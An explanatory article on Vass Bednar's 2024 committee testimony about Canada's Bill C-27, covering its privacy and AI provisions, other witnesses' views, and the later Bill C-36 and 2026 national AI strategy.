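# Vass Bednar's testimony and commentary on Canada's Bill C-27 and its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

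## What was Bill C-27, and how did Vass Bednar come to testify on it?

Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, was a Canadian federal bill that would have replaced the country's private-sector privacy law and created its first general law on artificial intelligence. The government introduced it in June 2022, and it died in January 2025. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU) held months of hearings on the bill. Vass Bednar, who ran a master's program in public policy at McMaster University in Ontario, testified on 31 January 2024. She gave about five minutes of prepared remarks on privacy, AI oversight and competition, then took questions from four committee members.

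### Three acts in one bill

Bill C-27 was a second attempt to replace the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which dates from 2000. The first, Bill C-11, lapsed when Parliament was dissolved in August 2021. *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), written for the Library of Parliament, explains that the new bill took over the content of C-11 with some changes and added an act on AI.

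The Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA) contained most of the bill's privacy provisions. It would have kept consent as the legal basis for collecting, using or disclosing personal information, with some exceptions. Individuals would have gained the right to erasure and to an explanation of decisions that automated systems make about them. The federal Privacy Commissioner would have gained the power to issue orders and to recommend penalties of up to $10 million or 3 percent of an organization's gross global revenue, whichever was higher. Organizations convicted of certain offences, including obstructing the commissioner, could have faced fines of up to $25 million or 5 percent of that revenue.

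The Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal Act would have created a tribunal to impose those penalties on the commissioner's recommendation. The tribunal's decisions would have been subject to judicial review but not appeal.

The remaining act, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), had no counterpart in C-11. It was also shorter than the CPPA, with 41 sections compared to 130.

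### How AIDA would have worked

AIDA covered private-sector AI in international and interprovincial trade. It did not apply to federal government institutions, or to products and services under the control of the defence minister or the heads of Canada's two main intelligence agencies.

Its main duties applied to what the act called high-impact systems. Anyone who designed, developed or offered an AI system would first have had to determine whether it was one. If it was, they had to set up measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output, and then monitor whether people followed the measures and whether the measures worked. They had to keep records, including their reasons for classing the system as they did. Those who offered or ran a high-impact system had to publish a plain-language description of its uses, its outputs and the steps they had taken against its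 risks. If its use caused material harm, or was likely to, the person responsible had to notify the minister as soon as feasible.

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act defined harm and biased output narrowly. Harm meant physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss to an individual, so damage to a community or a market did not count in itself. Biased output meant output that disadvantaged someone, without justification, on a ground of discrimination that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits.

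To enforce these rules, the minister could demand records, order an audit at the company's expense, and order the company to act on the findings. The minister could also order operators to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Breaking the main duties carried fines of up to $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue. Separate, more serious offences, such as knowingly releasing a system that was likely to cause serious injury and then did, carried fines of up to $25 million or 5 percent of global revenue. Individuals could face up to five years less a day in prison for these offences.

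AIDA left much to be decided later. It set out duties but no criteria for identifying a high-impact system, so a company reading the bill in 2022 could not tell whether it had any of those duties. Cabinet would have set the criteria by regulation. Regulations would also have defined "material harm" in the reporting duty, set the qualifications for auditors and established the whole scheme of administrative penalties. Cabinet would also have chosen when the act took effect.

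The other weak point was the regulator. The minister was responsible and could designate a senior official as Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner (the AI commissioner) and delegate to that person any power except making regulations. The act did not require the minister to appoint anyone. The government planned to have the commissioner work inside Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department that drafted AIDA and also promotes Canada's AI industry.

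### The minister's amendments

François-Philippe Champagne, the minister of innovation, science and industry, told INDU on 26 September 2023 that the government would consider changes to both the CPPA and AIDA. Two days later the committee asked for drafts. He sent an overview on 3 October and, according to the law firm Fasken's *Bill C-27* (2023), the full text of the AIDA amendments on 28 November. In the accompanying guide, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) acknowledged that people had wanted to know which systems were high-impact, and that some saw a conflict of interest between the department's enforcement and economic roles.

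On the first complaint the amendments went a long way. A schedule to the act would have listed seven classes of use, and a system intended for any of them would have been high-impact:

- decisions about employment, such as hiring, pay and dismissal;
- decisions about whether to provide services to an individual, of what type, at what cost and in what order of priority;
- the use of biometric information to identify people or to assess their behaviour or state of mind;
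- the moderation and ranking of content on online platforms, search engines included;
- health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices that other law already covers;
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the parties before them;
- policing.

Cabinet could still have added, changed or removed classes, but only after considering set criteria, including effects on human rights and wider social harms.

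The amendments also added a category for general-purpose AI systems, which are designed for use in many fields, including ones their makers had not contemplated. Before first releasing such a system, a company would have had to assess its foreseeable adverse impacts, mitigate the risks, test whether the mitigation worked, and have a qualified third party assess its compliance. If the system generated text, images, audio or video, the company would also have had to make "best efforts" to let the public recognize the output as AI-generated, either unaided or with free software. The department chose that softer standard because watermarking, the obvious technique, was still immature. Any AI system that a person might reasonably mistake for a human being, whatever its class, would have had to identify itself as AI.

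The department conceded less on independence. The statute itself would have given the AI commissioner investigative powers to conduct audits, enter premises and test systems. The commissioner would also have published an annual report and could have exchanged information with other regulators, including the Privacy Commissioner and the Commissioner of Competition. But the office would have stayed within ISED, and the minister would have kept the power to order companies to correct problems.

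INDU received this text two months before Bednar appeared. Her remarks on transparency for general-purpose systems concern the amendments, because the 2022 bill had no such category.

### From second reading to prorogation

The bill took ten months to reach committee. According to Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session*, the government introduced it on 16 June 2022, and the House debated it at second reading on six days between November 2022 and April 2023. On 24 April 2023, members approved it in two votes, 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, and sent it to INDU. Hearings opened on 26 September with testimony from Champagne.

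On 14 February 2024, Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal member, said the committee had heard 86 witnesses over 20 meetings and received 59 written briefs, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #111 for Industry, Science and Technology*. He was answering witnesses who thought the government had consulted too little, and he added that the ministry had held more than 300 meetings of its own and that the regulations would take another two years of consultation. Parliament's own list also shows 20 meetings before that day's. Bednar was one of three witnesses on the bill at the seventeenth of these.

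After the hearings, INDU moved to clause-by-clause review, in which a committee works through a bill's text and votes on amendments. The committee met on the bill 13 more times between 8 April and 26 September 2024, a period that included this review, but never reported the bill back to the House. The bill lapsed at prorogation, the formal end of a parliamentary session, as government bills still in progress do. According to Parliament's record, the session ended on Monday, 6 January 2025.

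### Bednar at meeting 107

Bednar came to the bill largely through her work on competition policy. She was executive director of McMaster's Master of Public Policy in Digital Society program and an adjunct professor of political science there. She was also a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation and a fellow with the Public Policy Forum, both Canadian think tanks. She wrote a newsletter called "Regs to Riches" and sat on an advisory committee to the provincial privacy commissioner. She told INDU that much of her work was rooted in competition issues. openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Industry, Science and Technology* shows that she had appeared before the committee earlier in the same Parliament as one of a group of competition specialists.

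*Evidence, Number 107* (2024), the official transcript from the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, shows a hurried session. About ten votes in the House had delayed the members, and the chair, Joël Lightbound, apologized and warned that they had only until about seven o'clock. The committee's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024) show that the meeting started at 5:47 p.m. and the C-27 portion ended at 7:00. In that time the committee elected a vice-chair, heard three opening statements and completed all the questions. It then turned to an unrelated inquiry.

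Bednar spoke first, by video. She appeared as an individual, and neither the transcript nor the minutes record who proposed her as a witness. Andrew Clement, a professor emeritus in the University of Toronto's Faculty of Information, also joined by video and spoke only about AIDA, which he wanted the government to withdraw and redraft. Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the same university and at the Vector Institute, an AI research centre, attended in person and focused on weaknesses in the bill's data protections. Of the eight members who asked questions, four questioned Bednar and the rest questioned only Clement and Papernot.

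Bednar opened by saying that she had been "on a sabbatical of sorts for the past year" and had not followed every element of the debate in detail. This had made her a little anxious about appearing, but she resolved to be as constructive as she could. Under questioning, she said that algorithmic collusion, in which pricing or bidding software keeps prices above the competitive level, was an area of interest and research for her but "not my main area". She also noted that others had made more substantive suggestions about the AI commissioner's powers. Her testimony is therefore best read as a policy generalist's reaction to the bill's direction, and her silence on a given clause is not evidence of what she thought of it.

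The committee's papers appear to contain nothing from Bednar on the bill beyond what she said in that one session. Clement referred members to his written brief and Papernot promised them a note, but Bednar mentioned no brief of her own. Her earlier appearance was not part of the C-27 study.

### Federal AI law since the bill died

Canada still has no general AI law in late 2026. After the April 2025 election, the new prime minister, Mark Carney, appointed Evan Solomon as the country's first minister of artificial intelligence. According to Baker McKenzie's *Canada federal government releases refreshed national AI strategy* (2026), that September Solomon opened a 30-day consultation, which drew more than 11,000 participants, and convened a task force to advise on a new strategy.

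Carney launched the result, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) has six pillars. Under the first, on protection, the government promises a consumer privacy law with a fundamental right to privacy, online safety laws, and rules against "surveillance pricing", its name for the misuse of personal data to set the prices people pay. It also promises $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which studies and tests AI models, as well as work on watermarking and a certification program to help people recognize trustworthy AI products. Much of the rest of the strategy is about growth, including a target of raising the share of businesses that use AI from 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034. Nothing in the protection pillar resembles AIDA's duties on high-impact systems. *Canada's AI strategy promises to protect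 citizens* (McLauchlan, 2026) reported experts' view that the strategy proposed no new regulatory measures for how companies and individuals use AI.

The privacy law has since reached Parliament as Bill C-36, which has no AI act and drops the idea of a tribunal, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. As part of the same reform, Solomon has proposed a Canadian Digital Safety Commission to oversee private-sector privacy and online safety. In September 2026 he called it "a regulator with teeth", as McLauchlan reported in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* (2026). The commission would be able to issue binding orders and impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, the same ceiling C-27 had set for privacy penalties, but the bill had not yet passed.

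Some AI lawmaking has moved to the provinces. In November 2026, Saskatchewan introduced a bill on deceptive AI content that would require people to disclose AI use in certain circumstances. The province calls it the first legislative framework of its kind in Canada (Kervin, 2026, *Saskatchewan introduces bill targeting deceptive AI content*).

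## What did she say about privacy and consent?

Bednar told INDU that the CPPA was not the most consumer-centric privacy law among jurisdictions, but that it gave businesses clarity and did not overburden small ones. She then quoted the phrase "beyond what is necessary" from the consent rules and asked who would decide what was necessary, and when, but did not offer an answer. Under the bill, the business would have decided first, and a regulator could have overruled it later.

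Her criticism was brief. In the committee's transcript, she presents it as already well known and doesn't name a jurisdiction that did better or a clause that fell short. Her praise was just as general, though the bill gives it some support. Every organization would have needed a privacy management program with policies, staff training and a way to handle complaints, but it would have had to design the program around the volume and sensitivity of the information it held, so a corner shop with a mailing list could have done less than a bank.

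Papernot, who testified beside her, had heard a different view from the companies that sponsor the Vector Institute, many of them small. He said they wanted more clarity because they saw so many penalties in the bill. But he was answering a question about AI, while Bednar was talking about privacy.

### "Beyond what is necessary"

The phrase comes from clause 15(7) of the CPPA, which would have prohibited a business from making people consent, as a condition of getting a product or service, to the collection, use or disclosure of personal information beyond what was necessary to provide it. For example, a furniture shop could require an address to deliver a sofa, but it could not require a list of the buyer's contacts as a condition of the sale.

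The bill also required a business to determine and record its purposes before or when it collected data, and to collect only what those purposes required. A reasonable person also had to consider the purposes appropriate. This depended on the sensitivity of the data, the legitimate needs of the business, whether a less intrusive method would work as well at a similar cost, and whether the loss of privacy was proportionate to the benefits. This requirement applied even when the business did not need consent.

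Under these rules, the business would be the first to answer Bednar's question, because it designed the product and recorded the purposes, which together determined what was necessary. The Privacy Commissioner could then investigate and order a change, but by then the business would usually have the data. If the business later found a new use for the data, it would have to record the new purpose and ask for consent again, unless an exception applied. Bednar did not go through these steps, but later in the meeting she said that people should not think of privacy as unregulated, because the digital economy was already highly regulated, "mostly by private actors".

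### When a business did not have to ask

Clause 15(7) mattered only where a business needed consent, and often it did not. The exceptions that matter most for Bednar's examples are these:

- **Business activities.** A business could collect and use personal information without consent where this was necessary to provide something the person had requested, to secure its own systems or to keep a product safe. Cabinet could add other activities by regulation.
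- **Legitimate interest.** A business could do the same for any activity in which it had a legitimate interest that outweighed the potential harm to the person. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told INDU that this was one of the most significant exceptions, according to openparliament.ca.
- **Internal research.** A business could use personal information for its own research, analysis and development if it first de-identified the data, for example by removing names.

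Other exceptions covered matters such as fraud, debt collection, emergencies, statistics and "socially beneficial purposes".

The first two exceptions applied only if a reasonable person would expect the collection or use and the business was not trying to influence the individual's behaviour or decisions. For legitimate interest, the business also had to identify likely harms and take reasonable steps to reduce them. But the business assessed this itself, and the Privacy Commissioner would see the written assessment only on request. Bednar's question about who decides therefore applies to the exceptions as much as to the clause she quoted.

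She returned to consent when Ryan Williams, a Conservative member, asked whether the bill would make Canada uncompetitive. She said the largest firms claim a right to use anything on the public web to inform their models and business decisions, and asked how any other firm could compete with that. The CPPA had an exception for publicly available information, but it covered only the kinds that regulations specified, so a photo or post would not have qualified merely because it was online.

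### The loyalty program

Bednar wanted people to be able to get loyalty discounts "without trading your privacy to use them". She gave this example in passing and did not apply the clause to it, which is hard to do.

Suppose a grocer takes 5 percent off the bill for members who let it keep a record of everything they buy. To apply the discount, the grocer needs to know only that the shopper is a member, which a card with no name could show. A points program needs a running total of spending, but not a list of items. The grocer needs the full purchase history only if the reward depends on it, as with a coupon for the brand of coffee the customer usually buys.

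This lets the grocer easily get around the clause by calling the service "personalized rewards" instead of "5 percent off", because the purchase history is then necessary to provide it. The Privacy Commissioner could have applied the appropriate-purposes test and pointed to the flat discount as a less intrusive method. The grocer could have replied that a flat discount does not bring it comparable benefits, because it offers discounts in order to get the data.

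It is also unclear whether the product or service in the clause would be the groceries or the loyalty program. If it is the groceries, the clause does not help, because anyone can buy them without joining the program, so the grocer has not made consent a condition of buying them. If it is the program, the clause applies. The second reading seems more natural, since people sign up for the program separately and get something from it, but the wording allows either.

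A household that spends $150 a week on groceries would give up $7.50 a week, or $390 a year, by staying out of the program. If the grocer has raised its shelf prices to pay for the discount, that household pays more than it did before the program existed. The CPPA protected a customer's right to refuse, but clause 15(7) set no limit on how much refusing could cost. Members could also have withdrawn their consent later, subject to the reasonable terms of their contract. The grocer would then have had to explain the consequences and stop collecting the data, but the withdrawal clause did not require it to keep giving the discount.

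The bill would have done more to help people return to an online store without seeing "so-called special offers" based on past browsing or purchases, another of her examples. Such offers are meant to influence what people buy, so the store could not have used either of the first two exceptions and would have needed consent. It could have relied on implied consent where appropriate, given what the shopper would reasonably expect and how sensitive the data was, so some shoppers would still have had to opt out. Her remaining examples, individually tailored prices and search results that favour a platform's own products, have more to do with competition.

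### A nutrition label for privacy

Bednar suggested that Canada probably needed either "a nutrition facts label approach to privacy" or a registration requirement, which she then described for new AI systems. Nutrition labels give the same facts in the same order on every package, so shoppers can compare two products in seconds. She did not say what a privacy label would contain or who would check it.

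The CPPA already had most of the contents for such a label. For consent to be valid, a business would first have had to give the person five pieces of information in plain language:

- why it wanted the data;
- how it would collect, use or disclose it;
- the reasonably foreseeable consequences;
- the specific type of data;
- the names or types of any third parties that might receive it.

Notices had no standard format, so each business could have written its own at any length, and few people would have compared them. A standard label on each loyalty program would fix this by showing shoppers, for example, that one grocer keeps a spending total while another keeps every receipt and shares it with advertisers.

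Comparing labels helps only people who have a choice, though. If every nearby grocer runs the same kind of program, the labels will look alike. A label also lets the business decide what is necessary, and it doesn't reduce what people give up by refusing. Bednar hoped to avoid "onerous audits", so her idea would need a lighter way to catch false labels, such as complaints and spot checks.

During the clause-by-clause review in 2024, government officials raised a different concern, that asking for consent too often causes consent fatigue, in which people agree to whatever appears on the screen. This is a reason to have exceptions. If a store does not have to ask before using an address for a delivery, its customers may pay more attention when it asks for something unusual. A label would make each request quicker to read but would not reduce the number of requests. Labels and exceptions can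 work together, and Bednar, who called consent critical, did not say that businesses should ask every time. But fatigue is a weaker argument for the legitimate-interest exception than for routine deliveries, because under that exception the business weighs its own interests against the customer's.

### Papernot on de-identification

Papernot was concerned about what happens to data once a business has it. He told INDU that the CPPA relied too much on de-identification, which "creates a false sense of security". He gave the example of public transit records from the Australian state of Victoria. The state had replaced the ID on each traveller's smart card with a random one before releasing the data. Researchers found their own random IDs by looking up trips they had taken. They could then find their colleagues' IDs because they knew some of their colleagues' trips. With those IDs, they could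 see every other trip the colleagues had made, including weekend outings and visits to the doctor. Papernot added that AI can automate this kind of search and that each new data leak makes it easier by giving attackers more facts to match.

The grocer's records have the same weakness. Someone who knows what a neighbour bought on three or four dates might well find that neighbour in a file with no names and see their other purchases. Under the internal research exception, the grocer could have used such a file without asking its customers. The CPPA required safeguards for de-identified data and restricted attempts to re-identify people, but a legal restriction does little to stop someone who has stolen the file.

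Papernot preferred methods that protect people through how an organization analyzes data. His main example was differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can change the result of an analysis, usually by adding random noise. He said it would have protected the colleagues in the transit case. Differential privacy does not depend on modifying the personal information itself, so he thought it fit poorly with an act that expected organizations to modify that information.

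Under questioning, he went further and said that it is impossible to anonymize data at all. The transit case supports only the narrower claim that detailed records of individuals are very hard to disguise, while a single total for a whole city reveals far less. Differential privacy suits statistics, such as how much coffee a store sells on Mondays, but a grocer that wants to send a particular customer a coupon has to know who the customer is. The law still needs a rule about consent for that kind of use.

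### What Bill C-36 would change

The government introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026. It would replace the privacy rules in PIPEDA with a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. The law firm Osler's *The Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)* (2026) describes the proposed act as substantially similar to the CPPA.

The necessity limit that Bednar picked out probably carries over to the new bill, since Osler finds no material difference from the CPPA in the consent requirements. *Bill C-36* (2026), by CIPPIC, a public-interest technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, confirms that organizations could not collect more than necessary and would have to identify their purposes. The grocer could still describe its program in a way that required the purchase history, but doing so would be riskier because collecting data for an inappropriate purpose would now carry penalties.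 The new bill also counts inferences about an identifiable person as personal information, so the rules would cover a grocer's guess that a household has a new baby.

The exceptions have changed more, becoming looser in some ways and stricter in others. A business could now rely on legitimate interest to disclose data as well as to collect and use it. It would have to weigh only "reasonably foreseeable" harms, where the CPPA referred to any potential harm, and Osler thinks this may give businesses somewhat more flexibility. But the business would also have to carry out a privacy impact assessment. The exception still would not cover attempts to influence people, so special offers based on browsing history would still need consent. YourAdChoices' *Bill C-36*, from an advertising industry program, highlights this limit as important for digital advertising.

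Bill C-36 addresses part of Papernot's criticism of C-27. It drops the exception for statistics and research and the one for disclosing data for socially beneficial purposes, which was the example he gave INDU. But businesses could still use de-identified data for internal research without consent, and Osler notes that this could include machine learning.

The bill has no standard privacy label, but it requires businesses to tell the public more about what they do without consent. According to the law firm MLT Aikins' *Implications of Canada’s proposed privacy overhaul Bill C-36 for organizations*, they would have to publish how they apply the exceptions to consent, including legitimate interest. Miller Thomson, another law firm, expects these descriptions to appear in privacy policies, which are hard to compare and which few people read.

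CIPPIC is more worried about consent itself, because Bill C-36 requires "valid" consent instead of the current standard of "meaningful" consent. The CPPA had already made this change. Under PIPEDA, consent is valid only if the person would understand what they are agreeing to. Osler says the bill replaces this definition with a list of what the business must disclose. A label could disclose everything on the list even if nobody understood it.

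The bill would also move the final decision on what is necessary from the Privacy Commissioner, an independent officer of Parliament, to a planned digital safety commission with three to five members appointed by cabinet. One member would investigate and propose penalties, others would review those decisions, and either side could appeal to the Federal Court. CIPPIC calls the loss of independence troubling.

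Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026) shows no second-reading debate by late July, and Parliament's record still had the bill at second reading in late August. In September, Rijo's *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (2026) reported that the fall session would decide the bill's fate. Even if it passes, businesses may have years to prepare, since Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) reported that the law was not expected to take effect until about 2030. No comment by Bednar on Bill C-36 has come to light, though she may well have made one.

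## How did she want AI to be regulated?

Bednar wanted binding federal rules for AI, a stronger and more independent commissioner to enforce them, and regular revision as the technology changed. She also wanted people to be able to tell when AI had generated something, and she wanted companies to register new AI systems with the government. Most of these proposals built on AIDA as the minister had proposed to amend it, but the register would have been new. She set out nearly all of them in a little over 200 words of her opening remarks, so they lack detail, and some are hard to reconcile.

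### The AI commissioner

Bednar agreed with earlier witnesses that the AI commissioner should be "more empowered, perhaps as an officer of Parliament", and properly funded. An officer of Parliament, such as the Auditor General, answers to Parliament instead of a minister. She shared the concern of Brian Masse, the New Democrat on the committee, that the commissioner would lack the strength or budget for the job. According to the committee's transcript, she saw "a natural tension" in having the AI work done within ISED, and said Canadians would benefit from a commissioner with a more independent mandate and voice.

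The amendments that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada drafted gave the commissioner investigative powers and some protection from political pressure. The minister could request an audit, but if there were no reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, the commissioner had to refuse and explain why in writing. But the minister could also leave the post empty and exercise the commissioner's powers personally. Christelle Tessono, a technology policy researcher at the University of Toronto, pointed out to INDU two weeks after Bednar's appearance that the commissioner would serve at the minister's discretion.

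Making the commissioner an officer of Parliament would have dealt with the last problem, but it would not have settled who gives companies orders. If the minister kept that power, as the amendments proposed, an independent commissioner could find a breach and then have to wait for the minister to act. On 5 February, Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, suggested to the committee an office that would be totally independent of ISED, have the power to impose penalties or require corrections, and let the public report problems to it directly.

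### Knowing what AI has made

Bednar supported making the output of general-purpose AI systems identifiable, as the amendments proposed, and said this was "also critical for the result of any algorithmically generated system".

This would have extended the duty considerably. A tool that only clones voices is probably not a general-purpose system, so its maker would not otherwise have had this duty. Neither would the maker of software that sets prices or ranks job applicants. The public description of a high-impact system would have told applicants only that an employer used AI for hiring, not that AI had rejected them. Bednar did not say what a label on a price or a ranking would look like.

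Even for general-purpose systems, the amendments allowed a company to rely on a watermark that people could detect only with free software. Few people would run such software on every video they scroll past. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher and scientific director of the Quebec AI institute Mila, made a more practical suggestion to INDU, that services such as Zoom and social media platforms should state clearly whether content came from AI or a human. Cabinet could have prescribed further measures of this kind, but the amendments did not require it to.

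### A register of new systems

Bednar suggested taking inspiration from labelling and manufacturing, where governments have long required disclosure. Companies would register "novel AI systems with ISED" so the government could track potential harms and the "justifications for them entering into the Canadian market".

AIDA had no register, and it left companies to classify their own systems. Under the amendments, the commissioner could order a company to hand over its assessment and then dispute it, but only if the commissioner knew the system existed. If a company wrongly decided that its hiring software was not high-impact, it would publish no description and the commissioner might never hear of it. With a register, the commissioner would have been able to find such systems.

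It would also have needed a definition of "novel", since companies update their software all the time. The amendments contained a test that could have worked. A modified system counted as distinct if, for example, the change could create different risks or make existing safeguards less effective. ISED could have asked companies to register again only in those cases.

The register's scope is less clear. Rick Perkins, a Conservative member, told INDU about a company in his riding that was training AI to tell a scallop from a surf clam. Read literally, Bednar's proposal would cover that system if it was new. Bengio also wanted a register, but only for systems above a certain level of capability, which would exclude the shellfish system. His register was stricter in other ways, since developers would have to register and demonstrate safety before a system was fully trained, and the regulator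 would use what it learned to set conditions for future permits. He agreed when Jean-Denis Garon, the Bloc Québécois member, compared this to the approval of new drugs.

Bednar did not say whether ISED could reject a system. Her phrase "keep tabs" suggests that companies would only have to notify the government. But a justification is of little use unless someone can reject it, and giving ISED that power would make it a licensing body. AIDA did not go that far. It would have let the minister stop a system only over a breach of the act or a risk of imminent and serious harm.

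A licensing role would also worsen the "natural tension", because a department that promotes AI would be judging companies' claims about its benefits. Jim Balsillie, who helped build BlackBerry and founded the Centre for Digital Rights, gave the committee a reason to doubt that ISED would judge them strictly. He said the minister's claim that AI had many benefits for Canadians relied on a single source, Scale AI, a program that ISED helps fund. The articles cited as evidence, he said, merely announced newly funded projects.

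Bednar may have wanted the register at ISED anyway because the commissioner was going to work there. "With ISED" may just have meant "with the regulator", and she raised the tension only later, in reply to Masse. If the commissioner had become an officer of Parliament, the register could have moved too. No member asked her about it.

### Checking the register without onerous audits

Bednar hoped to avoid "onerous audits" and "strange secondary economies" that might be less necessary than they seemed. The second phrase probably referred to businesses that make money from compliance work. The amendments could well have created such an economy through their third-party assessments of general-purpose systems. Ordinary audits would have been rarer, since the commissioner needed reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken the rules or was likely to. Tessono wanted more auditing, with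 a commissioner who could audit proactively.

Without checks, a register would contain only what companies chose to write in it, and some entries could be wrong even if the companies were honest. Papernot warned INDU that the explanation given for an AI system's predictions can be disconnected from how the system makes them. He compared this to greenwashing and said it could lead to misleading claims that a system was not biased.

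If the government had waited for complaints and accidents, it would have missed some problems. Clement noted that everybody hears about a plane crash, while the problems caused by a complicated digital system are spread out and hard to analyze. For example, if a hiring tool rejects slightly too many older applicants at each of 200 companies, no applicant will see the pattern.

A better option would be to test a small random sample of registered systems each year. The amendments already let the commissioner test systems as part of an audit, so the main change would be to allow these tests without suspicion. Most companies would hear nothing after filing their entry, but none could be sure of that in advance. The commissioner could also compare the entries with the reports that operators had to file when a system caused serious harm or its safeguards failed. This is still auditing, but Bednar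 objected only to onerous audits, and the burden on most companies would be light.

### Provincial rules and later revision

Bednar expected that provinces might create their own AI frameworks to resolve ambiguities in the federal one, and said Canada should "embrace and celebrate that". AIDA left them room because it covered only international and interprovincial trade. The amendments also required cabinet to consider whether provincial law already regulated a use adequately before changing the list of high-impact uses.

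She proposed no specific change here, and she did not discuss the cost to companies that operate in several provinces. Frédéric Gonzalo, a digital marketing consultant who testified beside her in 2025, told the House of Commons ethics committee that small businesses in Quebec did not know where to start with that province's privacy law, while a large organization such as Loto-Québec had lawyers to apply it. Several provincial AI laws could make compliance even harder for small businesses.

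Her call for revision was also general. She told Ryan Williams, a Conservative member, that the worst thing Canada could do was treat policy as unchangeable, and that the law would be a "living document". Cabinet could already rewrite much of AIDA by regulation, but some critics objected to that power. Perkins did not want to give the department unlimited authority, and he said legislation usually takes five to ten years to come back to Parliament.

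Other witnesses proposed ways for people outside cabinet to take part in the updates. Clement wanted a mandatory review cycle with public consultation and an independent moderator. Tessono suggested to INDU that a parliamentary committee hold public hearings on the act every year or every few years, and that the minister be required to respond to each review within 90 days. Bednar's comments are consistent with either proposal, and also with leaving the updates to cabinet.

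### Self-regulation

Garon recalled that unregulated markets in the 19th and 20th centuries had produced monopolies and abuses of consumers, which led to antitrust law. He asked Bednar whether regulating AI now was as important, or whether the industry should regulate itself.

Bednar said she was "not in favour of prolonged self-regulation". She blamed much of the lack of regulation on the American approach of the late 1990s, known as "permissionless innovation", which she thought Canada had echoed. She acknowledged that firms often had their own policies, but said it was time for Canada to "formalize just where that bar is set".

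Garon then asked whether Bill C-27 was too permissive. Bednar did not think it enshrined pure self-regulation "when it comes to privacy and the use of data", because complying with such a massive piece of legislation would cost companies money.

Her conclusion is correct, since both the CPPA and AIDA contained duties and penalties, but the size of a bill is weak evidence for it. The conclusion is also modest, because a law can rule out pure self-regulation and still leave companies to make many of the important decisions, as AIDA did when it let them classify their own systems. She referred only to privacy and data, so her answer does not show that she thought the AI rules were strict enough.

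When Garon raised the same subject with Bengio five days later, Bengio said self-regulation could be a good intermediate step because companies can start quickly. But he said that without mandatory rules, responsible companies would have to compete with the "worst guy in the class". Bednar's word "prolonged" is consistent with a similar view, but she did not explain what she meant by it.

### Whether to pass AIDA

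Bednar agreed that Canada urgently needed to modernize its laws and said she was excited about the direction it was taking. But she did not call for AIDA's withdrawal or say whether Parliament should pass it, while other witnesses took much more definite positions.

Clement's first choice was to send AIDA back for redrafting. If that was politically impossible, he wanted the committee to separate it from the privacy parts of the bill and make at least seven other changes, including a ban on some very high-risk systems. His main complaint was that the public had never been consulted. The minister had cited more than 300 meetings, but Clement analyzed the department's own list and called the minister's account of it misleading. "Overwhelmingly, ISED held meetings with business organizations," he told INDU. He counted 223 meetings, of which 36 were with "U.S. tech giants" and only nine were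 with Canadian civil society organizations.

The 223 may have been all the meetings on the list or, as Masse understood it, only those with business. Civil society had about 4 percent of the meetings if the 223 were all of them, and less if they were only the business meetings. Clement found no meetings with organizations representing the people AI was most likely to affect, such as consumers, workers and immigrants.

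Balsillie wanted a "complete restart", with AIDA removed from the bill and ISED no longer drafting it alone. He thought passing such a flawed law would deepen people's fears about AI by showing that policy-makers could not prevent its harms.

Bengio thought waiting was more dangerous. He told the committee that superhuman AI might be only a few years away and that an imperfect law was "better than no law". He still wanted amendments, including one adding national security risks to the list of high-impact uses. He also wanted some duties, beginning with his register, to apply as soon as the law passed, before the full regulations were ready.

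The disagreement depends partly on whether Canada could have repaired a weak law later. Bengio relied on regulations to do this, while Clement believed that no amendment could make up for the missing consultation. Bednar's idea of a "living document" is closer to Bengio's view, but she also wanted an independent commissioner, as Clement and Balsillie did. Neither position amounts to support for or opposition to the bill. No op-ed or newsletter post by Bednar that names Bill C-27 or AIDA is known, though some may exist.

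### What she told the ethics committee in 2025

On 3 December 2025, Bednar testified to the House of Commons ethics committee for its study of AI regulation. By then she was managing director of the Canadian SHIELD Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, and she appeared with her colleague Matthew da Mota. Her focus had shifted from the design of a general AI law to particular uses of AI.

She told the ethics committee that Canada had treated AI mainly as a data governance problem, while companies were already using it to shape markets and culture. She called this "a present-day deployment challenge" and gave three examples: AI-generated music, algorithmic pricing, and AI systems that make payments without a person starting them. She asked whether the principles in Canada's Bank Act, such as fairness and explainability, should apply to these payments. She also said that Canada had tried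 to regulate both the composition and the application of AI systems in a single piece of legislation, and suggested separating the two. She seemed to be describing AIDA, but did not name it.

She now argued more strongly that people should know when they are dealing with AI, which she called "knowability", and objected to chatbots that let customers believe they are talking to a human. The amendments to AIDA would have banned this in one of her examples, a shop's chatbot, but not in the other, a federal government chatbot that answers immigration questions, because AIDA did not apply to federal institutions. She also wanted rules for labelling AI-generated music. AIDA's identification duty probably would not have covered a program that makes only music, so labelling its output would have required the wider rule she had suggested in 2024. When a member asked whether public awareness might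 work better than controls, she answered, "Absolutely not", and said the problem was deliberate deceit.

She said less about institutions. When Michael Barrett, a Conservative member, asked what reforms would protect AI oversight from political cycles, she could easily have proposed an independent commissioner, but she talked about knowability. She did not mention a register either, although she noted that other products had to meet standards before they reached the market, while apps and websites did not.

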